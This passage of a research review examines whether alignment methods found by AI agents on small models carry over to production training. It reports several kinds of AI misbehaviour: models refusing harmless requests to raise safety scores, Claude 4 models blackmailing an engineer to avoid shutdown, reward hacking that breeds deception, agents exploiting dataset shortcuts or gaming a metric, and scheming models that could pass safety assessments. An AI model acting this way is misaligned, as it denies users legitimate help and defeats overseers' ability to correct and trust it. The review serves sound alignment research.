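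Direct evidence on post-training methods is weaker. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained Qwen 2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on school mathematics problems. SimPO, a variant of direct preference optimisation that adjusts for answer length, ranked last of five methods at 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters but first at 7 billion. At that size it scored 85.8%, compared with 76.4% for supervised fine-tuning.

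Much of this apparent reversal may come from the strict scoring, which required answers in a particular format. Li reports that more flexible scoring would lower SimPO's score at 7 billion parameters by 4.9 points and raise that of supervised fine-tuning by 3.9, leaving them less than a point apart. The 7-billion-parameter runs also trained only a small set of added parameters, while most of the smaller models were trained in full, although Li found that this made little difference at 3 billion. The study is a good reason to check a ranking at more than one model size, but it is not strong evidence that the ranking of alignment methods often changes with size, especially since it measured mathematics and not safety.

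### Automated searches that crossed scales

Agents have found improvements on small models that carried over to larger ones. Fortune (2026) reports that AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had a coding agent spend two days improving the training of a small language model. The agent, part of a system Karpathy called "autoresearch", ran 700 experiments and found 20 changes that helped. Together, these changes cut the training time of a larger but still fairly small model by 11%.

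According to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), the agent's changes to a 12-layer version of Karpathy's nanochat model carried over to a 24-layer version. The time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, fell from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, then to 1.65 hours after a second round. In an online exchange (achierius and karpathy, 2026), Karpathy explained that the second round included new architectural features as well as tuning.

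This was an easier transfer than moving an alignment method into production. The model became larger, but the code, the type of training and the goal stayed the same. The agent was also reducing a loss, which improves smoothly and is much less noisy than most safety scores. The project's rules helped too, because nanochat accepts an improvement to its leaderboard only if it works across different model depths, according to a guide on Mintlify. The 11% figure is the gain at the larger size, so judging how much of the benefit survived also requires the gain at 12 layers.

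A developer also can't assume that gains from separate experiments will combine in full. When Gundlach and colleagues combined the innovations they had tested one at a time, the total speed-up was 7.9 times, compared with the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the individual results. Karpathy's test avoided this problem because it measured all 20 changes together.

*Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* (2023) describes an evolutionary search for a better optimizer, which repeatedly altered small programs and kept the best. As the search went on, scores on the small proxy tasks kept rising while results on larger tasks began to fall, a problem the researchers call meta-overfitting. They responded by retesting promising programs on progressively larger tasks and dropping the ones that failed at each stage. This process produced an optimizer called Lion.

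Retesting methods in stages, on larger and larger models, takes far less compute than testing every method at full size. Suppose the first stage tests 1,000 methods using one unit of compute each, and each later stage tests a tenth as many methods with ten times the compute per method. Testing 1,000, then 100, then 10, then 1 uses 4,000 units in total. Testing all 1,000 at the largest size would use a million.

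Lion's later record was mixed. Wen, Hall and colleagues found that it stayed close to AdamW in speed, sometimes faster and at most about 5% slower, but fell further behind as models grew. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports that Lion and a similar optimizer could beat AdamW on small models with large batches, but lost that advantage on larger models. Retesting had removed methods that failed at the sizes the researchers tried, but it could not rule out a slow decline at larger sizes.

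### Methods that small models cannot use

Staged retesting can also miss methods that work only on larger models, because a method that fails on the smallest model never reaches the next stage. In the weak-to-strong study, Wen and colleagues found that ideas based on reinforcement learning and in-context learning (learning from examples placed in the prompt) mostly failed on their small models. They attribute this to the models' limited abilities and think such ideas might work on more capable ones.

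Reinforcement learning has a clear reason to behave this way, because it needs some successful answers to reward. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds 0.1% of the time has a 1.6% chance of producing anything to reward in 16 attempts. At a success rate of 10%, the chance is 81%. The same method therefore gives the weaker model almost no useful feedback. In Li's experiments, one form of reinforcement learning did worse than supervised fine-tuning and three preference methods at 0.5 billion parameters, but better than all of them at 1.5 billion. The smaller model could already solve about a fifth of the problems, so this was a change in relative performance and not a sharp threshold.

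A method can also start out worse than the baseline and improve steadily relative to it with scale. In the earlier example, suppose a fourth method has A = 1.05 and α = 0.105. It raises the loss in the small experiment from 3.00 to 3.05, so a search at that scale would reject it. However, it overtakes the baseline at about 17,000 times the compute. Gundlach and colleagues say such algorithms may exist, but they haven't identified one.

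Conversely, a method found on a large model may fail on a small one. Wen and colleagues note that this might happen if the method relies on a strong model's untrained judgment. This matters little to a developer who only cares about the large model, but it makes a failed replication on a small open model weak evidence against a method developed on a frontier model.

Wrongly rejecting a method is also harder to notice than wrongly accepting one. If a promising method doesn't transfer, the developer finds out the first time it tries the method in production. If a good method fails on the proxy task, nobody tries it in production, and the mistake can go unnoticed indefinitely. One remedy would be to test a few rejected methods on the next larger model, choosing those that depend on abilities the small model lacks.

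## What do studies of distribution shift say about gains on new data?

A method that beats its baseline often still beats it on new data, even when every model scores lower there. Most of the early evidence comes from image classifiers. Recent work on language models partly confirms this pattern, but also shows that a method can pass a test on new data by exploiting a feature that the new data happens to share with the old.

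### Three kinds of distribution shift

Let x be an input and y its correct label. In the agents' weak-to-strong task, x is a request with two responses, and y is the better response, A or B. The probability of seeing a given input with a given label can be split in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x) = P(y) × P(x | y)

Each kind of distribution shift changes one of these terms.

| Kind | What changes | What stays the same | Example in preference data |
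|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(x), the inputs | P(y given x) | Requests change from small talk to tax questions, but people would still judge any given pair of responses the same way |
| Label shift | P(y), how common each label is | P(x given y) | A used to be better half the time, but is now better 80% of the time because it comes from a newer model |
| Concept shift | P(y given x), the correct label for an input | Possibly the inputs | Earlier annotators preferred the more detailed response, but the company wants the shorter one |

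Label shift is the easiest to correct. If a well-calibrated model gives A a probability of 0.7 on data with balanced labels, that probability should rise to about 0.90 on data where A is right 80% of the time. Covariate shift is harmless if the model has learned the right rule and can apply it to unfamiliar inputs. Under concept shift, the old labels are wrong for the new purpose, so collecting more of them doesn't help. A move to production can involve all three shifts at once.

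### A model's accuracy and a method's advantage

A drop in a model's accuracy on new data doesn't show whether the method used to train it has lost its advantage over a baseline. Suppose a model trained with a new method scores 80% on the original data and the baseline scores 75%. If they score 68% and 63% on new data, the model has lost 12 points but the method has kept its 5-point lead. If they both score 79%, the model is almost as accurate as before, but the method no longer helps.

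A drop in accuracy on new data isn't enough to decide whether a developer should adopt a method. Most studies of distribution shift also test finished models, so they cover only part of what can go wrong when a developer trains another model with the method.

### Lower scores, same order

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built new test sets for two image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, by following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet, but the order of the models hardly changed. On ImageNet, the relationship was roughly

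new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

with both accuracies in percent. Because the slope is greater than one, leads grew slightly. For example, a network called ResNet-152 beat the older VGG-19 by 4.1 points on the original test and 5.1 on the new one, although both lost more than 11 points.

Small choices in building the test had a large effect on the scores. Recht and colleagues asked crowd workers which photographs matched each label, then built three test sets from the same pool of candidates. Compared with the original test, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower on the set whose photographs workers approved as often as the original images, but 2.1 points higher on the set of photographs they approved most often.

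They offer a simple model of why the order might survive. Each classifier has a skill s, and the difficulty of the images follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Then

accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Changing the difficulty changes every score but never the order, because the classifier with more skill always does better. The model assumes that one number captures how good a classifier is. Two alignment methods that teach different things could easily violate that assumption.

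*Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found similar patterns in a much larger study of more than 3,000 trained models. After the accuracies were rescaled, a straight line explained 99.6% of the variation in new scores for the rebuilt ImageNet test and 98.4% for satellite images from later years. Changing a model's design, settings or length of training usually moved it along the line but not off it.

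The pattern failed badly on tissue images from a hospital missing from the training data. Models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on the new one. Miller and colleagues also show mathematically that the pattern can break if someone who knows the models chooses the shift. This is a concern for safety training because people who write jailbreaks can study a released model and look for inputs on which it fails.

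An older experiment, which Miller and colleagues describe, comes closer to testing transfer. Kornblith and others took image models trained on ImageNet and trained them further on new tasks. The models with higher ImageNet accuracy tended to do better on those tasks.

### Do rankings of language models survive?

Recent studies suggest that models rank similarly on a new test when it measures much the same ability in much the same form. *SHELF* (2026) compares 24 embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers, on identifying the subjects of texts. The models ranked in a similar order on its synthetic collection and on two natural ones. In an earlier round with fewer models, the rank correlations were 0.88 and 0.78, where 1 would mean an identical order.

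Rankings from commonsense benchmarks were much less useful for predicting performance on other tasks. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports that models typically moved six or seven places in the rankings, and that few of the top three kept a top-three place.

Unfamiliarity with a task can cause some of this reshuffling. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) found that the ranking of models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, matched their ranking on a close variant but not on MathQA, another mathematics test. After the researchers adapted each model to the task, the GSM8K and MathQA rankings agreed much better. A method could likewise seem to lose its advantage because the model is unused to the new format. Wen and colleagues suspect something close to this happened with Claude Sonnet 4.

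*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence because it compares training methods with their baselines. It reports retests of published models on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition, with each score averaged over ten runs. The table shows how many percentage points each model gained over the model its developers started from.

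| Method | Type of training | Gain on AIME 2024 | Gain on AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIMR | Reinforcement learning | 10.0 | −0.9 |
| Oat-Zero (7B) | Reinforcement learning | 7.3 | 0.1 |
| STILL-3 | Reinforcement learning | 6.0 | 1.7 |
| FastCuRL | Reinforcement learning | 7.6 | 4.7 |
| DeepScaleR | Reinforcement learning | 8.3 | 8.0 |
| OpenThinker | Supervised fine-tuning | 18.2 | 18.7 |

Some gains carried over in full and others disappeared, even though the new test was just the next year's edition of the same competition. Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that many reinforcement learning methods overfit the older test.

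Difficulty may also explain part of the loss. Each edition has 30 questions, so LIMR's ten-point gain is only three more correct answers. Its starting model solved fewer than three questions on the harder 2025 edition, and a method that mainly helps with easier problems would have had little effect there. LIMR also raised accuracy on another benchmark, MATH-500, from 64.3% to 76.5%, so it probably did more than fit one competition.

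### Models that tie on one test and diverge on another

A strong correlation across thousands of models is little help in comparing two models with the same score. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training pipeline underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. These models can behave very differently in use, even if they differ only in their random seed. The researchers found this in every application they examined, including medical imaging and language processing.

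Underspecification differs from a conflict between the training data and the intended use. If the data favours a wrong rule, every model trained on it should make similar mistakes. If the pipeline is underspecified, some models may learn a good rule and others a bad one, yet all score about the same on the usual test. Retraining with several seeds helps distinguish the two problems. Underspecification also matters for production, because a developer who can afford only one full training run gets only one of the possible models.

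Language models show the same effect. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, fine-tuned models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Three training runs of a model with 6.7 billion parameters averaged 94.3% on the usual test, with a spread of ±1.3 points. The same runs averaged 68.8% ±13.3 points on a set of science questions called SciTail.

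The researchers also examined whether success on one new test predicts success on another. Across checkpoints from the same training runs, they removed the part of each new score that the usual test could predict and correlated what was left. The correlations were sometimes positive and sometimes negative, even for the same pair of tests on different models. Larger models did not give more consistent correlations.

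The findings of Miller and colleagues are of limited help in choosing between agents' methods. When the models range from very weak to very strong, much of the correlation comes from differences in general ability, and that part helps little in choosing between methods with similar scores.

### Special methods against a tuned baseline

The field of domain generalisation has produced many methods for making models work in unfamiliar settings. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared eight of them with standard training, which minimises the average error on all the training data. The study used seven image datasets, tuned every method in the same way, and trained 45,900 networks. No method beat standard training's average accuracy by more than one point. With settings chosen using data from the training domains, the best method averaged 67.2% and standard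 training 67.0%.

Their baseline also beat the published results of earlier special methods. They suspect this was mainly because they used a larger network, more varied training images and careful tuning. Part of the earlier methods' apparent advantage came from weak baselines, as with the optimizers that seemed to double training speed.

Results on one dataset suggest that some special methods could help. The dataset consists of coloured digits, and the relationship between colour and the correct label changes from one domain to another. Invariant risk minimisation tries to find features whose relationship with the label stays the same in every domain. It scored 51.8% against the baseline's 52.0% when the researchers tuned both on the training domains, but 70.2% against 58.5% when they tuned both on the target domain. The method could therefore help a great deal, but only with settings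 that tuning on the training domains did not find.

Both concerns remain in newer work. *Is Large-scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, from 2025, argues that it is unclear whether domain generalization methods have improved or whether better pretraining explains their higher scores. OpenRS's developers reported that reinforcement learning improved a language model's results on several mathematics tests by 10 to 15%, but when Hochlehnert and colleagues repeated the evaluation, they found no statistically significant improvement over the starting model.

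### How a shortcut survives a change of data

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) argue in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that many failures of neural networks share a cause they call shortcut learning. The model relies on a pattern that works on the usual test but is not what its developers wanted it to learn. D'Amour and colleagues, for example, describe a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink doctors drew around suspicious marks.

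Suppose one model classifies coloured digits by colour alone, and colour indicates the right label 90% of the time in the original data, 80% in a second dataset and 10% in a third. Its accuracy will match those figures. Suppose another model uses only shape and is 75% accurate on all three. The colour model scores 15 points higher on the original data and five points higher on the second dataset, but 65 points lower on the third. It will score lower than the shape model only on test data where colour is right less than 75% of the time.

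*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) shows that when a shift can expose reliance on a misleading pattern, the strong correlation between accuracy on old and new data should disappear. Most of the leading benchmarks the paper examined still showed that correlation. A strong correlation may therefore mean that the misleading patterns the models rely on also hold in the new data.

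Average accuracy on new data can also hide declines within some groups of examples. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found groups of examples within common benchmarks on which models with higher accuracy on the original data did worse. Some of these groups made up more than half of the test set.

### Why the agents' shortcuts passed

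The shortcuts that agents found in mathematics and code also passed Wen and colleagues' out-of-distribution tests. In mathematics, an agent found that the most frequent answer to a problem was often correct. In code, an agent grouped the solutions by the model that wrote them and identified which groups had more correct ones.

The tests changed the questions, taking mathematics problems from AIME instead of the original collection and harder coding problems from the same collection as before. But Wen and colleagues probably assembled the solutions the same way for the old and new problems, so the patterns remained. This would explain the result, though they don't explain it themselves.

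To prevent shortcuts, the code data included equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions at each level of difficulty, but this isn't enough. Suppose two models each write 100 solutions to some easy problems. The stronger model gets 70 right and the weaker one 30, so the labels are balanced. Labeling all of the stronger model's solutions correct and all of the weaker model's incorrect would still be 70% accurate.

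Suppose that on harder problems the stronger model gets 40 right and the weaker one 10. To balance the labels, the researchers keep all 50 correct solutions and a third of the 150 incorrect ones, which leaves 20 incorrect solutions by the stronger model and 30 by the weaker one. The same rule now classifies 40 + 30 = 70 of the 100 solutions correctly, so the shortcut works exactly as well as before, even though the problems are much harder and the labels are balanced.

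If a production model had to judge solutions that all came from one model, this shortcut's accuracy on balanced data would fall to 50%, which is no better than guessing. The out-of-distribution test would not have revealed this weakness.

### Testing without the pattern

A shifted test is informative about a possible shortcut only if it breaks the pattern the shortcut depends on. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a good example. Earlier researchers had found that reinforcement learning improved Qwen2.5 models on MATH-500 even when the rewards were random. Wu and colleagues suspected that the models had seen the problems in pretraining. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B.

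The researchers then generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. Training with correct rewards still improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B, but random rewards gave no reliable gain. Testing on a different set of old, public problems might not have revealed this, because the model could have memorised those too.

For the agents' code methods, a similar test would use solutions from a single model, or equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from each model. For mathematics, it could include only one solution per problem, so there would be no most frequent answer to find.

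This approach works best when researchers know which pattern to break. When they don't, they can have separate teams build test sets from different sources, which makes it less likely that every set contains the same accidental pattern.

Researchers also need to know which patterns will persist in production. If a developer always samples many answers to each problem, the most frequent answer may be a useful clue. A test that removes that clue could lead the developer to reject a method that would have worked.

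## What does production training contain that the proxy task leaves out?

A developer's training pipeline already includes alignment training, continues long after any single addition, and has to produce a model that people find useful. A short proxy task aimed at a single failure leaves these conditions out, so even a sound method can lose much of its benefit in production.

### The developer may have fixed the problem already

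How much a method gains depends on what it is compared with. In *Athanor*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) had four Claude Opus 5.5 agents use public data to train Qwen3-4B-Base, a model fresh from pretraining, into a good general assistant. In 104 hours, and for about $12,000, the agents raised its average score on six tests of general ability from 15.9 to 67.3. Qwen's own instruction-tuned version scored 66.5. On a second set of tests, which the agents did not know about, the agents' model scored 48.2 and Qwen's scored 47.9.

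The agents gained 51.4 points over the raw model, but only 0.8 over the version Qwen had already released. This is impressive automated research, but Qwen would gain almost nothing on these tests by switching to the agents' recipe. Combining the two recipes might do more, but only if they teach the model different things.

The same arithmetic applies to alignment. Suppose an untrained model misbehaves in 40% of test conversations. A new method used alone prevents 60% of those cases, which lowers the rate by 24 percentage points. A production recipe that prevents 70% of them lowers the rate to 12%. Adding the new method to that recipe lowers the rate by another 7.2 points if it prevents 60% of the remaining cases, and by nothing if it only prevents cases the recipe already prevents.

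Chen and colleagues deliberately searched on models with plenty of room to improve, so what they found is more likely to overlap with what production training already does. All ten failures are well known and have public benchmarks, so frontier developers have probably trained against most of them.

The production baseline also keeps improving, so a method that beats the current training recipe may add less to a later one. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, tested OpenAI's released models on traits such as honesty, fairness and openness to correction. Scores rose from o3 to GPT-5 and again to GPT-5.5.

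Jagadeesh and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison, training two models from the same starting point with the same amount of compute. One received OpenAI's standard mixture of reinforcement learning data. For the other, they replaced 5% of the mixture with conversations that reward beneficial traits. The second model did better on 44 of 53 alignment tests that other researchers or teams had built independently, and the average improvement was 9.1 points. Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, and the model did significantly worse on three tests.

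People, not agents, developed this method, and the standard mixture may leave out some of what OpenAI does to align a released model. Still, the method improved results when added to realistic training, and developers need to know whether a new method does that. Few studies of agent-found methods make this comparison. The trial on Claude Sonnet 4 used production infrastructure, but Wen and colleagues attribute its failure to the model's weak preference margins, not to overlap with existing training.

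### Does the effect survive later training?

Later training changes the same parameters that an alignment method changed, and often nothing in the later data rewards the behaviour the method produced. Chen and colleagues did not test whether such behaviour persists through long reinforcement learning, and *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) lists nearly the same question as open.

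How much later training weakens a model's alignment seems to depend on the type of training. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) summarises earlier research in which supervised fine-tuning weakened the effects of safety training even when the new data was harmless. Reinforcement learning on mathematics and code appears to do less damage if it includes a KL penalty, which discourages the model from drifting away from its original outputs. But when a model can earn rewards by cheating, reinforcement learning can produce deception and sycophancy.

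Reinforcement learning may do less damage partly because the model learns from its own attempts, so training can only reinforce behaviour it already produces. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) describes earlier safety training as a buffer because it makes harmful attempts rare. In one test environment, two base models of about 7 billion parameters learned to exploit the reward in harmful ways, while safety-trained chat models of the same size showed little or none of this behaviour.

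A buffer of this kind can fail over a long run. If a model tries a harmful trick in one attempt out of a thousand, a run with 160,000 attempts includes about 160 chances for training to reward it.

Plaut measured persistence directly, in agents that use simulated tools. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, trained four open models for safety and then for helpfulness, and calculated

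persistence = (safety after both − safety after helpfulness training only) / (safety after safety training only − safety after helpfulness training only)

In Plaut's experiment, 84% of the gain from safety training persisted after helpfulness training. The figure would be 84% if, for example, models scored 1.0 out of 3 on safety after helpfulness training alone, 2.0 after safety training alone, and 1.84 after safety training followed by helpfulness training. The second stage penalised each model for moving away from its safety-trained version, which probably helped preserve the gain. Long production training may allow more drift.

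Effects from much earlier in training can also persist. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) added synthetic documents about well-behaved AI to the pretraining data of a 6.9-billion-parameter model, making up about 1% of the total. In dilemmas with two possible actions, the base model chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 45% for a model trained without the documents. Both models then went through the same supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation. With a prompt telling them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with the documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the other model.

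The gap narrowed from 36 points to 25 after fine-tuning, mostly because the ordinary model improved, although the prompts used before and after were different. A third model, trained on documents about misbehaving AI, was worse than the ordinary model before fine-tuning, at 51%, but better afterwards. Anyone who tested only the base models would have ranked those two in the wrong order. Tice and colleagues did not include a reinforcement learning stage.

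Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, got a much less encouraging result. They invented a task in which a model dispatches trading ships, and trained a model on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and making the most money led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When they repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the examples (2%) replaced by ones in which the dispatcher put profit first, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time.

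In conversation, the second model recalled the charter as well as the first and endorsed it about as often, so a chat test would not have detected the change. In another experiment, the effect of the charter documents fell from 34% to 8% when the researchers replaced supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning and the model answered without reasoning first.

These results are easier to reconcile if how long a method's effect persists depends mainly on whether later data contradicts it. The 164 examples showed the model breaking the charter in the same kind of situation that the researchers later tested. Tice and colleagues' later training mostly concerned other matters, such as refusing toxic or dangerous requests. If this explanation is right, the amount of later training matters less than whether some of it rewards the opposite behaviour, such as finishing a task regardless of the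 consequences. A developer could look for such data before adopting a method.

### Safety learned in chat

Alignment training can also fail to cover the way people end up using the model. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all the alignment data for Anthropic's Claude 4 models consisted of conversations without tools. This had been enough for earlier models, which people mostly used for chat. But in tests where the model could act on its own, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers considered whether training had rewarded such behaviour, and concluded that the main cause was a gap in the safety training.

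The first remedy was to train Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations, which reduced the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Training on examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons reduced it to about 3%, and a larger set of these examples, with 85 million tokens, reduced it to about 1%.

A different dataset of only 3 million tokens, in which the user faces the ethical dilemma and the model gives advice, did just as well on the original test. The model trained on it also did better on a broader alignment assessment than the model trained on the larger dataset. An agent that received scores only from the original test would have had no sign that the smaller dataset generalised better.

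Kutasov and colleagues also trained a smaller Claude model on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's account of how the model should behave, and found that the resulting alignment gains survived reinforcement learning. But this reinforcement learning was aimed at harmlessness, so it was an easier test than a long run on programming or mathematics would have been.

Other models also show the gap between chat and action seen in Claude. Plaut tested 19 open models on tasks such as freeing disk space without deleting important files, and all of them did poorly on safety. They typically acted at the first opportunity instead of finding out more.

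### Refusing more makes a model look safer

A production model has to be helpful as well as safe, and a search that measures only safety can score much better by making the model less helpful. Chen and colleagues saw this in two week-long runs on larger open models. In each run, twelve agents tried to reduce ten failures at once, and a Petri audit of 548 conversations scored every submission.

The combined score was the share of the ten failures that improved, multiplied by the geometric mean of the headroom closed on those failures. A score of 20 could mean that all ten failures closed 20% of their headroom, or that five closed 40% and the other five did not improve.

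| | GLM-4-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions scored | 340 | 227 |
| Submissions that passed every check | 267 | 137 |
| Best accepted score | 21.61 | 38.66 |
| Highest rejected score | 48.02 | 54.42 |
| Rejections involving refusal of harmless requests | 69 of 73 | 84 of 90 |

On the 32-billion-parameter model, the best accepted submission scored 21.61. Every submission that scored higher, up to 48.02, failed the refusal check because it made the model refuse too many harmless requests. The top one closed 58% of the headroom on self-harm, compared with 13% for the best accepted submission, and 88% on harassment and hate, compared with 33%. Without the refusal check, it would have won. A developer who then required a helpful model could have got at most 21.61 from the same search, less than half of the apparent gain.

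On the 72-billion-parameter model, the four highest-scoring submissions had also become worse at school mathematics. Reducing one of the ten failures rarely made another worse. In the smaller model's run, 116 submissions improved all ten, and only two significantly worsened any.

Plaut found a similar conflict. Across all the ways of training the four models, safer models tended to be less helpful, and the results fell close to a single line (R² = 0.77). Training for both safety and helpfulness only moved the models to another point on that line. Better strategies existed, such as gathering information and then offering the user clear options before doing anything risky, and some of the training examples contained them.

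Neither study proves that the conflict is unavoidable. Chen and colleagues point out that their best accepted score is only the best found in a week of searching.

### What the capability check could miss

In the main runs on small models, the check for lost ability was weaker than it may appear. Chen and colleagues tested each method on 300 knowledge questions, 200 mathematics problems and 200 instruction-following prompts. They rejected a method only if its 95% confidence interval on one of these tests lay entirely below the untrained model's interval.

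With 200 questions and a score near 70%, each interval extends about 6.4 points in either direction, so the two intervals stop overlapping only when the score drops by about 12.7 points. An ordinary test of the difference between the scores would detect a drop of about 9 points, because the two scores are unlikely to be far off in opposite directions at once. Chen and colleagues estimate that the check could miss losses smaller than roughly 11 to 13 points.

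Some of the accepted methods came close to that limit. For five of the ten failures, the reported method lowered the instruction-following score by 9.5 to 12 points, and the method for reward hacking lowered the mathematics score by 10 points. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten failures, which is harder to attribute to chance than a single drop of this size.

A developer would probably reject a change that lowered instruction-following scores by ten points, or use a milder version with a smaller safety benefit. Detecting a two-point drop would take about 4,200 questions per model, if the drop must be twice the standard error. The check also had no programming test, although writing code is one of the main uses of frontier models.

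### Expensive trials and broken runs

Searching directly in the production pipeline would avoid some of these problems, but each attempt costs much more and can fail for reasons unrelated to the idea being tested. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon applied Karpathy's autoresearch approach to its book recommendations, running more than 220 experiments on two systems over twelve weeks. One system finds books that a customer is likely to buy next, and each experiment on it took 9 to 19 hours on several graphics processors. The other sorts books into nested groups, and each experiment took less than an hour. An experiment on the first system cost about 760 times as much as one on the second.

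The agents ran into five recurring problems.

| Problem | Example |
|---|---|
| Broken runs | On the expensive system, 18% of experiments ran into faults such as crashes and timeouts |
| Forgetting | Agents tried training for 100 passes through the data at least six times, although their instructions said that it didn't work |
| Getting stuck | One run spent five experiments in a row on changes that made almost no difference |
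| Ignoring cost | An agent proposed a model that needed much more memory without mentioning the expense |
| Fixating on the score | An agent made the books in each group more similar by making the groups tiny, so that many held a single book |

When a method fails to transfer to production, the cause may be a bug in the run rather than a flaw in the method. When Amazon added a second agent to review code before each run, the agent found 14 bugs in the first script. One of them would have left an eight-processor job running on a single processor for more than ten hours. A developer who can run only a few production trials could easily reject a good method because of a bug like this.

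Chandran and colleagues checked their results more carefully than most. The best version of the expensive system included the customer's next purchase among its six suggestions 6.90% of the time on the best of 11 dates, and 6.18% of the time on average. A version that engineers had tuned by hand did so 3.79% of the time, so the gain was 3.1 points on the best date but 2.4 points on average. Choosing the best date therefore accounted for almost a quarter of the 3.1-point gain.

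The main design choices for the cheaper system were retested on a larger dataset before being kept. The best score for the similarity of books within groups was 0.691 on the original dataset and 0.692 on the larger one, so those gains carried over well. However, all of these results come from stored data. Trials with real customers had begun but had no results yet, so it is not known whether the improvements help people find more books they want.

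Better engineering can prevent many of the breakdowns. Zhou and colleagues gave their agents software that ran the training jobs, stored the models and recovered from crashes, and the agents completed their work in under five days. The resources needed for each attempt are harder to reduce, especially for failures that appear only over days of work.

### When no score measures the goal

Even with unlimited compute, a developer couldn't simply read off whether a powerful model is aligned. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this could make automated alignment research dangerously misleading, even if none of the agents tries to sabotage it. Their argument has five main steps:

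1. The research has to produce an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the next model is scheming, or covertly pursuing a hidden goal. To justify releasing the model, the estimate has to be accurate as well as low.
2. Producing this estimate involves fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as deciding how much a substitute test reveals about a powerful model, or combining many findings that rest on the same assumptions.
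3. People's flawed judgements on such tasks shape how agents learn to do them. The agents' work will therefore contain systematic errors that human reviewers don't notice.
4. These errors will probably be harder to find than errors in human research. Training agents to win approval leaves the mistakes that reviewers tend to miss. Agents also make mistakes that people don't expect, and copies of one model are likely to make the same ones. There will be more research to check, and some of the arguments may be too difficult for people to follow.
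5. In most sciences, later results expose such errors. In alignment, the result that exposes an error could be the release of a dangerous model.

A developer could then release a misaligned model while sincerely believing it to be safe.

Shared assumptions can be a very large problem. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model is scheming, and ten studies all find it safe. Each study would always clear a safe model, but also clear a scheming one 30% of the time. If the studies are independent, the chance that the model is scheming falls to about one in 700,000. Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten rely on a false assumption that would make them clear any model. The chance of scheming is then about one in 40, and another hundred studies of the same kind would hardly change it.

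Recent experiments support the claim that substitute measures can mislead. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on scenarios close to their blackmail test lowered the rate of misbehaviour on that test but not on separate automated audits. Baines and colleagues described a model that still endorsed its charter in conversation after it had mostly stopped following the charter. In both cases, though, the researchers discovered the problem by using a different test.

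In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike (2026) makes a case for optimism, arguing that researchers can already measure much of what they need to improve. They can score weak-to-strong methods by performance gap recovered (PGR) and test production models with automated audits similar to Petri's. Leike calls these audits very imperfect but says they have guided real training at Anthropic, whose models improved substantially on them between May and November 2025. Simple additions to the training data also brought blackmail and similar behaviour close to zero, starting with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

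This last example is weaker than it sounds. Kutasov and colleagues explain that Sonnet 4.5 had a low blackmail rate because it was trained on scenarios resembling the test, and that it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations. But the example also shows measurement working as Leike describes, since broader tests revealed the remaining problem and Anthropic changed its training for the next model.

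The disagreement is therefore mostly about future models. Bowkis and colleagues accept that people can often catch misalignment in current models. Leike concedes that researchers have made little progress on the hardest fuzzy tasks, and that current approaches will work less well once people can't understand what a model is doing. Leike hopes that by then developers will have a trustworthy AI researcher, about as good as a human one, that can take on the problem.

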